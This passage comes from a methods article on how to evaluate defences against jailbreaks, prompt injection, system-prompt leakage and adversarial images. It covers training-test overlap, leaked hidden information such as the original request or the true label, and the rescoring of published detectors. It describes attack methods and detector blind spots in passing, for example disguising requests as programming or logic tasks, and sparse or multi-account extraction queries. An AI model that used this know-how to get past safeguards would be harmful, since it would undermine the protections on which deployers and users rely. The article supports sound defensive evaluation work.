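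Separating the references from the test prompts rules out little beyond exact copies, because the published SAA prompts all contain the same underlying request and differ mainly in their suffixes. A score of 100% therefore shows that MTK can recognise one narrow template after seeing examples of it.

The Mistral result shows that sharing resources with the attack doesn't always help the defence. MTK flags prompts whose nearest references form an unusual pattern compared with those of harmless prompts, rather than scoring a prompt by its closeness to harmful references. Adding SAA-like references can therefore make an SAA prompt look less unusual. An inventory would list the same shared resource for all four models, and only the test shows that it helps on three of them but not on Mistral.

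One version of a defence can also be badly unrepresentative. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew Mistral's reference set from the same collections, keeping the test prompts and the rest of the detector fixed, detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100%. They averaged the table's results over three reference sets per condition, which is few given this much variation.

### Leaving out a source

Researchers often train detectors on prompts from many sources. In a leave-one-source-out test, they train the detector on all sources but one, test it on the source they left out, and repeat this for every source.

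Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this test to 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, planted instructions, harmful requests and harmless text. The detector was a simple classifier that used internal vectors from Llama-3.1-8B. Fomin measured its performance by AUC (also called AUROC), the probability that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

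The AUC was 0.996 in standard cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, and 0.912 when a whole dataset was held out each time. The drop in AUC was similar with vectors from Gemma-3-27B, but about twice as large with two smaller Qwen models, whose AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.845 and 0.829.

Results for individual sources are more informative because they compare performance on the same source with and without other examples from it in the training data. This keeps the difficulty of the attacks roughly constant, although Fomin used different samples for the two figures.

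| Test source | Accuracy with the source in training | Accuracy with the source left out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| Safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

A likely reason for the losses is that the classifier learns to recognise datasets. Eleven of the 17 sources in the main test are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so knowing a prompt came from one of them is enough to label it. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source from the same internal vectors 89.1% of the time. But the gap was still 12.5 points across five sources that mix attacks and harmless prompts. A related classifier's AUC also changed by only 0.1 points when Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets. Recognising the source may therefore contribute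 to the gap, but these experiments do not show how much.

The fall from 0.996 to 0.912 may also overstate the loss slightly. Fomin combined the scores from all the held-out tests before calculating the AUC, but each test used a separately trained classifier. A score of 0.7 from one classifier may not mean the same as 0.7 from another, which can lower the combined AUC even if each classifier ranks its own prompts well. Leaving out a source also reduces the amount of training data. An evaluator can control for this by removing the same number of prompts at random from the other sources and training another classifier.

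Conversely, the test understates the loss if the remaining sources resemble the missing one. Fomin warns of this for datasets built with similar methods. This is the reason to leave out whole attack families and every dataset that contains their output.

### Separating the attack from its content

Attacks from a new source usually differ in both method and subject matter. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *The Model's Tell*, a study of system-prompt leakage, in which an attacker tries to make a language model reveal its hidden instructions. They reserved 30% of the system prompts and 30% of the attack templates for testing, which gave four tests: both familiar, only the system prompts new, only the attacks new, and both new.

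They compared several detectors that use the probabilities a language model assigns to words. The simplest uses the probabilities of the last 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of the input. Another adds the opening of the hidden prompt to the input and measures how readily the model would continue with it. The main method, LeakGauge, adds a fixed sentence, "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt", and uses the probabilities of its words. These are the AUROC scores for Llama-3.1-8B:

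| Text whose probabilities the detector uses | Both familiar | New system prompts | New attacks | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 20 tokens of the input | 0.954 | 0.961 | 0.611 | 0.624 |
| Opening of the hidden prompt | 0.967 | 0.925 | 0.921 | 0.923 |
| Fixed sentence (LeakGauge) | 0.989 | 0.980 | 0.977 | 0.975 |

The new attack templates cause all of the first detector's drop in performance. New system prompts don't affect its performance, whether the attacks are familiar or new. Testing it with only new system prompts would therefore have suggested excellent generalisation, while changing both at once would not have shown which change caused the drop. The size of the drop also depends on the language model, with the detector's AUROC on new attacks ranging from 0.557 for Llama-4-Scout to 0.903 for two other models.

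LeakGauge, a detector, kept nearly all of its performance on new attack templates. Its AUROC was at least 0.94 in all four tests on each of 11 language models, for both hidden system prompts and private documents. Zhang and colleagues drew the familiar and new templates from the same two collections, Raccoon and LeakDojo, so some of the new ones may closely resemble templates used in training. But when they trained LeakGauge on Raccoon and tested it on LeakDojo, its AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.996.

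LeakGauge does use one piece of knowledge about the attack, the attacker's goal, which its fixed sentence describes. Replacing that sentence with an unrelated one about a weekend trip reduced the AUROC by an average of 0.178 when the attacks and system prompts were both new. Using this knowledge is not knowledge leakage, since anyone defending a hidden prompt already knows that attackers want to obtain it.

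Another experiment changed the type of leak. Some attacks are designed to extract the hidden text word for word, while others are designed to extract a translation or some other version of its meaning. On the second type, LeakGauge averaged 0.995 when trained on that type and 0.939 when trained only on word-for-word attacks. Both versions were tested on the same type of attack, so differences in attack difficulty are unlikely to explain the 0.056 drop.

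### A detector that kept its recall

The strongest result on unseen attack families comes from *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026). Its detector, AdvGuard, caught an average of 99.98% of the attack queries from families left out of training and raised no false alarms, which shows that not every detector relies on familiar attacks.

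How much this test proves depends on how different the attack families are. The four families in the main evaluation generate queries in quite different ways: repeated paraphrasing, optimisation (PLeak), a trained attack agent (LeakAgent) and mutation of existing prompts (PromptFuzz). They would look distinct to someone comparing their wording or programs.

All four attack families, however, send many related queries, and AdvGuard looks for this shared pattern. It first checks each query by itself, then links it to the most similar earlier query in the same session if the similarity is high enough. Once a group of linked queries reaches 30, a statistical filter checks whether the group is unusually large and closely connected. A final classifier examines the pattern and strength of the links, but not the wording of the queries. A family with new wording can therefore still have a familiar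 pattern of links.

This is a legitimate reason for a defence to generalise. If attackers need many similar queries to extract a prompt, a detector that recognises repetition will catch methods its developers have never seen. In a separate test, Nayan and colleagues placed AdvGuard between a language model and two attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Without AdvGuard, the attacks recovered the exact hidden prompt in between 73% and 95% of cases. With it, they did so in at most 1%.

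An attack family that needs only a few queries, or whose queries have little in common, would be a much harder test. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that very short sessions and sparse attacks may escape early detection, and that iterative attacks need not use similar queries. Their threat model also excludes attackers who spread queries over several accounts. The 99.98% therefore supports a claim about unseen attacks that send many related queries within one session.

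Recall on unseen families was higher than in much of the main evaluation, where it ranged from 91.14% to 100%. This is odd, because leaving a family out of training should not make it easier to detect. The two tests probably differ in some other way, such as the mix of queries. A more useful comparison would run AdvGuard on the same queries with and without the family in training. For the run without it, the developers would have to withhold the family from every trained part, including the classifier that checks individual queries.

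An evaluator can measure how different two attack families are for a given detector by training a small classifier to tell them apart using only the detector's inputs. For AdvGuard, these would include the pattern and strength of the links. If the classifier barely beats chance, leaving out one family is close to a matched test, however different the attack programs are.

### Why a fall on new prompts proves little

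A simpler and more common test is to score a finished detector, without retraining it, on a public benchmark and again on new prompts, and to treat the difference as evidence of memorisation. The scores may also differ because the new prompts are harder, require a different kind of judgement, or need a different detection threshold.

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) presents a small detector for jailbreaks and prompt injection, and also reports results for a competing detector from the company ProtectAI. The ProtectAI detector had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on 50 synthetic prompts that partly overlap with public data, but scored 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues call this evidence of memorisation and a complete failure to generalise.

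The two tests measure different things. The ProtectAI detector is meant to find prompt injection, while the attacks in JailbreakBench are harmful requests. A plain request for harmful information doesn't try to override a model's instructions, so an injection detector may be designed not to flag it. Fomin found that the same detector caught none of the direct harmful requests in a different collection of prompts. Those requests include the well-known AdvBench set, so novelty is unlikely to explain why the detector missed them. It also caught only 8% of instructions planted in documents and other external data, which suggests a weakness closer to its intended task.

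Neves and colleagues describe the ProtectAI detector's F1 of 0.000 as the best result from varying the threshold, but a full search would have found an F1 of at least about 0.67, because half of the 200 prompts are harmful and a detector that flags everything gets that score. At the reported threshold, the detector flagged 1% of the harmless prompts and none of the harmful ones. Its AUROC was 0.600, which is poor but better than chance. GuardNet's own best F1 of 0.714 is only slightly better than flagging every prompt.

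*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrails on public prompts and on 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell by 57.2 points, from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's fell by only 6.5 points. Young suggests that public test prompts may have contaminated the guardrails' training data.

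Accuracy depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 are harmful, while the public set contains far more harmless ones. Suppose a guardrail catches 30% of harmful prompts and allows 98% of harmless ones in both sets. If the public set were half harmless, the guardrail's accuracy would be 64% on that set and about 35% on the new prompts, a 29-point drop caused only by the different mix.

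But the mixture can't explain most of Qwen3Guard's drop. An accuracy of 33.8% means 49 correct answers, so it caught at most 49 of the 135 new harmful prompts, or 36%. To reach 91.0% accuracy on the public set, it must have caught at least 83% of harmful prompts, even if it made no mistakes on harmless ones. Its detection rate for harmful prompts therefore fell by at least 47 points. (Young's prompt counts add up to 100 more than the stated total, and the 83% comes from the reading that gives the lowest figure.)

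That leaves difficulty and the definition of harm. Many of the new prompts present harmful requests as research or business tasks, which Young expected to make them harder to detect. Others concern mental-health crises or borderline cases, where a guardrail's developer may have chosen a different policy. The annotators agreed closely on the correct answers, but the developers might have disagreed with them.

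### Controls for the three explanations

To control for the threshold, the evaluator sets it separately for each test, using other harmless prompts of the kind found in that test and allowing the same rate of false alarms. Tehabsim and colleagues used a curated set of instructions to set thresholds for MTK at a 5% false-alarm rate, but on prompts from real users the rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. In another of their tests, on Llama-2, detection of SAA rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-alarm rate increased from 5.4% to 7.6%, so a small change of threshold can create or remove an apparent collapse in detection.

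Reporting AUROC for both tests helps show whether the threshold is the only problem. GuardNet's AUROC fell from 0.947 on the synthetic prompts to 0.747 on JailbreakBench. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so GuardNet also became worse at ranking attacks above harmless prompts. But AUROC can't replace the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate, since MTK detected only 11.4% of SAA attacks on Llama-2 despite an AUROC of 0.942.

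To control for the task definition, the evaluator labels old and new prompts under the same written policy and removes those that fall outside the detector's stated purpose. The evaluator also reports detection and false-alarm rates separately, so that the mix of prompts doesn't affect the result. For the ProtectAI detector, a small test with old and new injection attacks and old and new harmful requests would be enough. If the detector caught both sets of injections but missed both sets of harmful requests, the difference in task would explain its misses. If it caught the old injections but missed the new ones, memorisation would become more plausible.

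Difficulty is the hardest of the three to control. One approach is to test each set of requests with each kind of presentation, much as Zhang and colleagues crossed system prompts with attack templates. For Young's test, this would mean putting the public requests into the new research and business settings and writing the new requests plainly. If Qwen3Guard caught the plain versions of the new requests but missed the public requests in the new settings, the presentation would explain the fall.

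Another approach is to compare the detector with one whose developers had access to neither set of prompts. Suppose the detector under test falls from 90% to 40%, and the comparison detector falls from 70% to 45%. The comparison detector lost 25 points on the new prompts, so only 25 of the first detector's 50 lost points need a further explanation. ImageNet-C-bar uses a similar idea, with new corruptions chosen so that a default classifier has nearly the same error as before. The subtraction assumes that added difficulty lowers both detectors' scores by the same number of points, which becomes less plausible the further apart their starting scores are. A comparison detector that also scored about 90% on the old prompts would make the result more reliable.

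## Checking what the defence reads while it is scored

Swapping word lists, templates or attack families does not reveal whether the evaluation code gives the defence hidden information. This leak can easily happen when an attacker disguises a harmful request. The evaluation code usually keeps the original request, because a judge needs it to decide whether the model's answer was harmful, and the code may also pass it to the defence.

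### Logging every input

The evaluator records everything that goes into each stage of the defence during the test, including text, images, labels and metadata. If a defence calls a model several times for one request, each call needs its own entry, because one stage may read the disguised request while the next reads the original. The evaluator then compares the entries with what the attacker sent, removes anything a deployed defence would not have, and reruns the defence on the same attacks. The difference in robustness gain between the two runs is the effect of the leak.

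Some defences for AI agents need to read more than what the attacker sent, such as the results of earlier tool calls or a record of where each value came from. *Ajar* (2026) describes a test harness that replays a recorded run and has a defence judge the agent's next tool call. A deployed defence would have collected this extra information during the run, so the harness reconstructs it from the replay. Removing it would understate what the defence can do.

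A settings file can't replace the log. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang and colleagues describe different experiments with byte-identical defence settings, although one added a system message that the program stored elsewhere. Grouping results by their obvious settings made runs under different conditions look like repeats whose results differed by 43 to 51 points.

The comparison should also cover whole strings. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 stored messages and found that all were different, as they should have been. If they had compared only the openings, the messages would have looked identical, because the disguises start with the same long preamble.

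A quicker check is to put a unique marker in the hidden field and search the logged inputs to each stage for it. Lorup's planted strings revealed nothing because the model never repeated them, but this search works even if no model repeats the marker. It would still miss a stage that receives a paraphrase of the hidden text or a score computed from it. To catch those, the evaluator can swap in the hidden field from another example and leave the attacker's message alone. If the defence does not use the hidden field, its decisions should change no more than they do when the evaluator runs the same test twice.

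### Who did the refusing?

When a guardrail stands in front of a language model, the guardrail can block a harmful request or the model can refuse to answer it. Researchers usually combine the two in published results and credit the guardrail with the total.

An evaluator can separate the guardrail's blocks from the model's own refusals without new runs. When the guardrail blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never receives the request, so the evaluator can count blocks by searching the stored responses for that message. A judge model then counts refusals among the rest. The match has to be exact, because a looser one would count some of the model's refusals as blocks.

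Zhang and colleagues did this for WildGuard, a guardrail that reads only text. They put it in front of two open models that accept text and images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. In two of the three settings, they used requests disguised as programming tasks or formal logic problems, with 100 requests for each combination of model and disguise.

| What WildGuard reads | Blocks by WildGuard | Refusals by the model | WildGuard's share of refusals |
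|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All of them | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

An attacker can create either of the first two settings, but only an evaluator can create the third. Zhang and colleagues call the third setting the granted reading, and use "deployable reading" for cases where the defence receives only what the attacker sent. A results table would normally describe all three settings in the same words.

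The image setting involves no leak, but it shows that a total combining the guardrail's blocks with the model's own refusals can mislead. WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests when they arrived as text and none when the same words arrived as a picture. It also let through every harmless request sent as a picture, so it wasn't separating harmful requests from harmless ones. Yet 91 of the 100 responses from InternVL3 were still refusals, close to the 100 with a guardrail that reads images, because InternVL3 refused most of the requests itself. Pixtral refused fewer requests itself, and the attack on it succeeded 60% of the time without a guardrail, 59% with WildGuard and 2% with the guardrail that reads images.

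A guardrail's share of refusals also differs from its gain. Under the programming disguise on InternVL3, WildGuard blocked 28 requests, but attack success fell by only nine points, from 57% to 48%. Most of the blocked requests would probably have failed anyway. The number of harmful requests blocked is hard to interpret without the number of harmless ones blocked, since a guardrail that blocks everything would score perfectly. WildGuard blocked 13 of 100 ordinary harmless requests, and 78 of 100 harmless requests chosen because they look harmful.

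### Grant inflation

Grant inflation is the gain under the granted reading minus the gain under the deployable reading. Zhang and colleagues measured it for WildGuard and two other defences, using the same two models and two disguises, again with 100 requests per combination.

ECSO is a defence for models that accept images. It prompts the model to check its own answer and, if the answer looks harmful, to describe the image in words and answer again without the image. ECSO does nothing when there is no image, so the researchers attached an unrelated image to every request. SemanticSmooth makes several paraphrases of a request, collects the model's answers to them and selects one by majority vote.

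| Defence | Gain, granted reading | Gain, deployable reading | Grant inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 38 to 59 points | 9 to 20 points | 24 to 47 points |
| ECSO | 8 to 38 points | −4 to 7 points | 12 to 36 points |
| SemanticSmooth | 2 to 57 points | 4 to 58 points | −3 to −1 points |

WildGuard's gain is much smaller under the deployable reading, but still real. ECSO's gain almost disappears, and none of its four deployable gains differed significantly from zero in paired tests. Someone who saw only the granted results would conclude that both defences worked well.

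SemanticSmooth's gains vary greatly with the disguise. Against the programming disguise on InternVL3, it reduced attack success from 57% to 2% under the deployable reading and to 3% under the granted one. It was much weaker against the logic disguise under both readings. Neither a low deployable gain nor a high granted gain is therefore a sign of leakage by itself, so the evaluator needs both numbers.

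Zhang and colleagues later repeated all these tests. The three defences stayed in the same order, and WildGuard's inflation was 21 to 44 points, close to the first result. ECSO's results were less stable, with inflation in one combination falling from 23 points to 10. The ranking is therefore better supported than the amount of inflation measured for each defence.

They also tested ECSO on commercial models. In six of seven combinations of model and disguise, the gain was inflated by 18 to 60 points. The largest inflation was on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where the gain fell from 63 points in the granted reading to 3 in the deployable one. In the seventh combination, on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two readings gave similar gains, 24 points granted and 27 deployable.

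The researchers had collected the two sets of results for the commercial models on different days, and the models may have changed in between. When they reran four of the combinations and took both readings in one campaign, inflation was 23 to 49 points, compared with 33 to 60 before. The time gap had probably exaggerated the effect, but most of it remained.

### Why it matters where the defence reads

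For WildGuard the explanation is simple. It classifies one piece of text, so replacing a disguised request with a plain one replaces its whole task. ECSO has four stages, and an input log of the request text would look like this:

| Stage of ECSO | Request text, deployable reading | Request text, granted reading |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives a first answer | Disguised | Disguised |
| The model judges whether that answer is harmful | Disguised | Original |
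| The model describes the image | Disguised | Original |
| The model answers again, without the image | Disguised | Original |

Before running the test, Zhang and colleagues predicted that the harm check would account for most of the inflation. That was a sensible guess, since the harm check is where ECSO decides whether to step in, and a plain request should make a harmful answer easier to recognise. To test it, they gave the original request to one stage at a time. These are the resulting attack success rates:

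| Model and disguise | No stage has the original | Harm check only | Image description only | Final answer only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, programming | 48% | 45% | 43% | 30% | 12% |
| Pixtral, programming | 52% | 49% | 45% | 26% | 29% |
| InternVL3, logic | 43% | 46% | 48% | 49% | 26% |
| Pixtral, logic | 47% | 51% | 47% | 44% | 35% |

The prediction was wrong. Giving the original request to the harm check made no clear difference anywhere, but giving it to the final-answer stage reduced attack success by 18 and 26 points under the programming disguise. Attack success fell because the model in that last stage was answering the plain request, with an instruction to be harmless, instead of the disguised request that the attacker had sent. ECSO hadn't become better at detecting the attack, and the test no longer measured how well it handled the disguise.

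The logic disguise fits this explanation less well. No single stage had a clear effect for this disguise, but giving the original to all three stages reduced attack success by 17 points on InternVL3 and 12 on Pixtral, though the 12-point fall could be chance. Zhang and colleagues don't attribute these falls to any stage.

The original request may help most when both the harm check and the final-answer stage have it, because the final-answer stage runs only if the harm check flags the first answer. The researchers gave the request to one stage or to all three, but never to two, so their results don't show whether this is true. The next test would be to give it to just those two stages.

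SemanticSmooth shows the other extreme. It always paraphrases the disguised request, and the model answers those paraphrases. The original request reaches only the judge that selects among the finished answers. Under the granted reading, the selected response changed for 96 of 100 requests on InternVL3 and for all 100 on Pixtral, but attack success barely moved because the new selections were about as harmful as the old ones.

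A defence can't always be given the original request. SAGE, a fourth defence in the study, wraps the incoming message in safety instructions and sends the result to the model. If SAGE were given the original request, the model would receive it too, and the test would no longer measure the disguised attack.

### How common is this?

The evidence comes from three defences, two open models and two disguises, plus the ECSO tests on commercial models. The three defences differ in much more than where they read the request, so their ranking alone can't show that the reading position causes the inflation. The one-stage-at-a-time experiment is better evidence for that, but it covers only ECSO and its results are clear for only one disguise.

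The absolute attack success rates also depend on the judge. When Zhang and colleagues had four judge models score the same ECSO responses to the programming disguise, the rates differed by a factor of two to four. The difference between test conditions was in the same direction under all four judges.

Someone could easily make this mistake without noticing. ECSO's reference code builds every stage from a single prompt field. This works when the attacker sends the benchmark's request unchanged. If the attacker disguises the request, whoever adapts the code has to choose whether to put the original or the disguised version in that field, and the program runs without an error either way.

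Zhang and colleagues looked for the same weakness in a widely used benchmark and the released code of four other projects. The benchmark stores the original request and the attacker's text side by side, without marking which is which. One defence's code stores both but never uses the original. Another defence reads only the model's output, so it can't receive the original request by this route. A third project keeps the two texts in separate, documented fields, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

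They found no inflated results in anyone else's published work. The only actual case they can point to is their own set of ECSO results on commercial models. They therefore claim that the way evaluation code represents a disguised request creates a risk of inflated results, and explicitly do not claim that the error occurs throughout the field. Five code bases are too few to estimate how often results are inflated this way, and the input logs that could be used to find out are rarely public.

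### A label hidden in the attack

An evaluation can also leak information through the attacked input. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) reports this in tests of defences for CLIP, a model that classifies an image by finding the best-matching text description.

The attack is standard. It changes the pixels in small steps within a fixed limit, and each step moves in the direction that most increases CLIP's error on the true label. Malik and colleagues run the attack against CLIP alone and add the defence afterwards.

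The two defences they examined, AOM and Defend-CLIP, try to reverse the attack's effect on CLIP's internal vector for the image. They add random noise to several copies of the image and average the vectors of those copies. If f is the vector of the incoming image and a is that average, the corrected vector is:

f + α(a − f)

The correction ends at the average when α is 1 and continues past it in the same direction when α is larger. AOM corrects every image, while Defend-CLIP corrects only those whose vectors react suspiciously to noise.

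A one-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose CLIP classifies an image correctly when its position on a line is above 0. The attack moves the image down four units, averaging noisy copies recovers three of those units, and α is 2.

| Image | Original position | After the attack | Average of noisy copies | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified, then attacked | 1 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
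| Misclassified, then attacked | −1 | −5 | −2 | 1 |
| Misclassified, not attacked | −1 | – | −1 | −1 |

In the top row, the defence restores a correct answer that the attack had changed. In the middle row, it corrects a mistake that CLIP was already making before the attack. The attack used the true label to choose a direction away from the correct class, so reversing that direction moves the image towards the correct class. The attack moves the image four units and the defence moves it six units back, and the extra two units take it across the boundary into the correct class. Without an attack, the defence has nothing to reverse, so CLIP's mistake remains.

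The leak depends on the overshoot. A spelling corrector that only restored the original words wouldn't leak in this way, because repairing a review that the classifier got wrong before the attack would bring back the same wrong answer.

Malik and colleagues call the effect label leakage. The defence receives this hint because the evaluator attacked every test image, including those CLIP already misclassified. A real attacker who wants CLIP to fail has no reason to alter those images, so a deployed defence wouldn't normally receive the hint.

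The measurements of the leak covered 12 collections with 142,606 test images in total. CLIP misclassifies roughly a third of these images before any attack. With the correction that leaked most, about two-thirds of those misclassified images, or tens of thousands, were classified correctly after being attacked. The leak grew sharply as α increased. It was largest at a moderate amount of noise, since very little noise hardly moves the vector and too much obscures the direction left by the attack.

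### The warning signs and the control

With α at 2.4, the reported accuracy under attack looked like this. CLIP's accuracy on unaltered images, without a defence, was 66.5%.

| Largest change allowed per pixel | Reported accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 73.5% |
| 4/255 | 81.9% |
| 8/255 | 80.6% |
| 16/255 | 85.3% |

An evaluator should be suspicious because accuracy under attack is higher than CLIP's accuracy without an attack, and it tends to rise as the attack gets stronger.

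If 85.3% of images end up correct and only 66.5% started out correct, at least 18.8% of images must have gone from wrong to right. This first sign doesn't prove a leak by itself, because a defence might genuinely improve the classifier.

A control without an attack can show whether the correction repairs CLIP's own mistakes or depends on the attack. Malik and colleagues applied the same correction to the same misclassified images without attacking them first, and only a handful became correct at any noise level. The correction could therefore repair few of CLIP's mistakes, and almost all of the apparent improvement depended on the attack.

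The first comparison should use the undefended model's accuracy, because a defended model can be more accurate under attack than on unaltered images. Malik and colleagues argue that it can't, but in their own results, with the leak removed, AOM was 50.6% accurate on unaltered images and 55.9% accurate under the weakest attack. AOM corrects every image, so it can damage unaltered images that CLIP would have classified correctly.

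Accuracy that rises with attack strength is a weaker sign of a leak. Malik and colleagues' own defence, ReACT-CLIP, adjusts the correction to each image. With the leak removed, its accuracy still rose from 58.5% at 1/255 to 61.0% at 4/255. They explain that it sometimes fails to recognise the weakest attacks and leaves those images uncorrected. This is plausible, so an evaluator who sees such a rise should run the control before calling it a leak.

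A result can show neither sign and still be inflated by leakage. At Defend-CLIP's published settings, where α is only 1.2, the leak added 3.7, 4.5, 2.3 and 0.5 points at the four attack strengths. Adding these to its leak-free scores gives roughly 51%, 51%, 30% and 11%. All four are well below 66.5%, and accuracy falls steeply under the stronger attacks, so these scores would not have alerted a reader to the leak.

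### Attacking only what the model gets right

To avoid the leak, Malik and colleagues attack only the images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly. The other images go to the defence unattacked and still count towards the total. An evaluator who has already attacked every image can often correct the score without new runs by counting an image as robust only if CLIP classified it correctly before the attack and the defended model classified it correctly afterwards. When Malik and colleagues rescored their runs this way, no setting exceeded 66.5%.

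This does not make the attack stronger. The attacker in these tests doesn't know about the defence and never adapts to it, so ReACT-CLIP's accuracy of about 60% across all four attack strengths applies only to that attacker. The attacks on correctly classified images also point away from the true label, and the defence benefits from reversing them. That benefit is fair against such an attacker, but one who knew about the correction could try to leave a misleading direction instead.

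*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports an earlier, related problem, "label leaking", in image classifiers trained and tested on an attack that alters the image in a single step. The classifiers became more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones. The attack used the true label to alter each image, and the classifiers had apparently learned to recognise the resulting pattern. The effect disappeared with attacks that didn't use the true label, and the paper recommends testing with those.

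But withholding the label may not always be enough. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found the same effect without giving the attack the true label, and attributed it to training on one-step attacks. In networks trained this way, a small step in the attack's direction could reduce the error instead of increasing it. CLIP's defences involve no such training, so that explanation doesn't apply to them, but the effect would still be a warning sign.

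### What the log misses

The attacker knows the original request in ECSO's test and the true label in CLIP's test, but the defender shouldn't know either. The two reach the defence by different routes. The test program passes the request to ECSO as a separate piece of text, so the request appears in a log of ECSO's inputs, and rerunning the test with only the attacker's text removes it.

CLIP's defences receive only the attacked image. The log matches what the attacker sent, pixel for pixel, and a rerun with only that image gives the same inflated score. Replacing the stored label after the attack wouldn't change the defence's output either, because the attack has already used it. The evaluator therefore has to check how the program chose which images to attack and what the attack was allowed to use.

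Besides the inputs, the log must therefore record the undefended system's answer before the attack and any hidden information the attack used. An evaluator can then find every case in which the system was wrong before the attack and right after the defence, and run the defence on the unattacked versions as a control.

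## Estimating how much of the gain the overlap explains

The crossed design needs two resources of the same kind and two versions of the defence. An evaluator who has only a finished defence and one set of attacks can make a rougher estimate by removing the overlapping attacks and scoring the defence on the rest. An evaluator who can retrain the system can also add overlap on purpose and measure how much the score rises.

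### Removing the overlapping attacks

In this invented example, a test contains 1,000 attacks, and 400 of them also occur in the defence's training data. The system stops some attacks even without the defence.

| Attacks | Number | Stopped without the defence | Stopped with the defence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 400 | 280 (70%) | 380 (95%) | 25 points |
| Others | 600 | 240 (40%) | 360 (60%) | 20 points |
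| All | 1,000 | 520 (52%) | 740 (74%) | 22 points |

Removing the familiar attacks reduces the defence's gain only from 22 points to 20. The defended system stops 95% of the familiar attacks, and its score falls from 74% to 60% without them. But the undefended system's score also falls, from 52% to 40%, and it has no defence that could have benefited from the overlap. Most of the defended system's 14-point fall is therefore due to the familiar attacks being easier to stop.

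If overlapping attacks make up a share s of the test, and the gains on overlapping and other attacks are G₁ and G₂, then:

gain = s × G₁ + (1 − s) × G₂

part explained by overlap = gain − G₂ = s × (G₁ − G₂)

Here that is 0.4 × 5, or 2 of the 22 points.

This calculation assumes that, without the overlap, the defence would have gained the same number of points on both groups. It might instead have removed the same share of failures from both. Among the 600 other attacks, the defence removes 120 of 360 failures, or a third. Among the 400 familiar ones, it removes 100 of 120. If it had removed only a third of those, it would have stopped 40 attacks, and the additional 60 it did stop account for 6 points of the overall gain. So overlap explains 2 points under the first assumption and 6 under the second, and we can't tell from the table which assumption is right. Both estimates are far below the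 14 points suggested by the defended system's score alone.

Rescoring can also miss part of the effect. If training on the familiar attacks made the defence better at similar ones, that benefit stays in the score after the familiar attacks are removed. This probably happened with PIGuard, because it did almost as well on the half of BIPIA's attacks that it had not trained on.

### What the rescoring of HiveTraceGuard-Pro can tell

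*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports overlap between its guardrail's training data and several of its benchmarks, and rescores the guardrail with the overlap removed from the benchmarks. The largest change was on the attack part of S-Eval, a safety benchmark, where the share of attacks caught fell from 80.6% to 78.4%. All the overlap there was in one category, which made up a tenth of the set and used publicly available jailbreak wrappers that appear word for word in the training data. The guardrail caught 99.6% of the attacks in that category.

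The score could hardly have fallen by more than 2.2 points, because the overlapping category makes up only a tenth of the test. If a guardrail catches 78.4% of the other attacks, catching every attack in that category raises its overall score by only 0.1 × 21.6, or about 2.2 points. The 21-point difference between the overlapping category and the rest is therefore more informative than the fall.

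Even that difference may not come from the overlap. The developers caution that removing the category changes the task, because it drops a whole attack family. Some wrappers may be easy to recognise without having seen them in training. The developers did not rescore competing guardrails, but reporting those guardrails' recall on this category would have helped. If guardrails trained without these wrappers also caught nearly all the attacks in the category, most of the difference would be explained by how easy those attacks are to detect.

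On Aegis-2.0, the estimate depended on what counted as overlap. Removing 199 exact matches barely changed the F1 score for harmful prompts, which went from 0.8229 to 0.8230. Removing every prompt that shared at least half its content with a training text reduced the score to 0.809. The false-alarm rate stayed between 15.8% and 16.1%. F1 also depends on the proportion of harmful prompts in the test, so a drop this small could have occurred because removing prompts changed that proportion.

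At least 27.1% of a Russian prompt-injection set overlaps with the training data, yet the guardrail's recall changed by less than 0.1 points whatever the developers removed before rescoring. The guardrail had missed only four of 4,417 attacks, and when a score is that close to perfect, rescoring cannot separate memorisation from skill. The developers say that the stability does not settle their concern.

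An English version of the same 4,417 attacks allows a partial comparison. The developers' scan found only 0.07% overlap with the training data, and the guardrail caught 88% of the attacks, compared with 99.9% in Russian. The 12-point difference can't safely be attributed to overlap, because nine of the 14 other guardrails in the comparison also did better in Russian, including Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B by 16 points. The scan also compared texts only within one language, so it could not detect English attacks that the guardrail had learned in Russian.

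### Adding overlap on purpose

In a deliberate exposure experiment, the evaluator trains one version of a system with some of the test items and another without them, then runs both on the same test.

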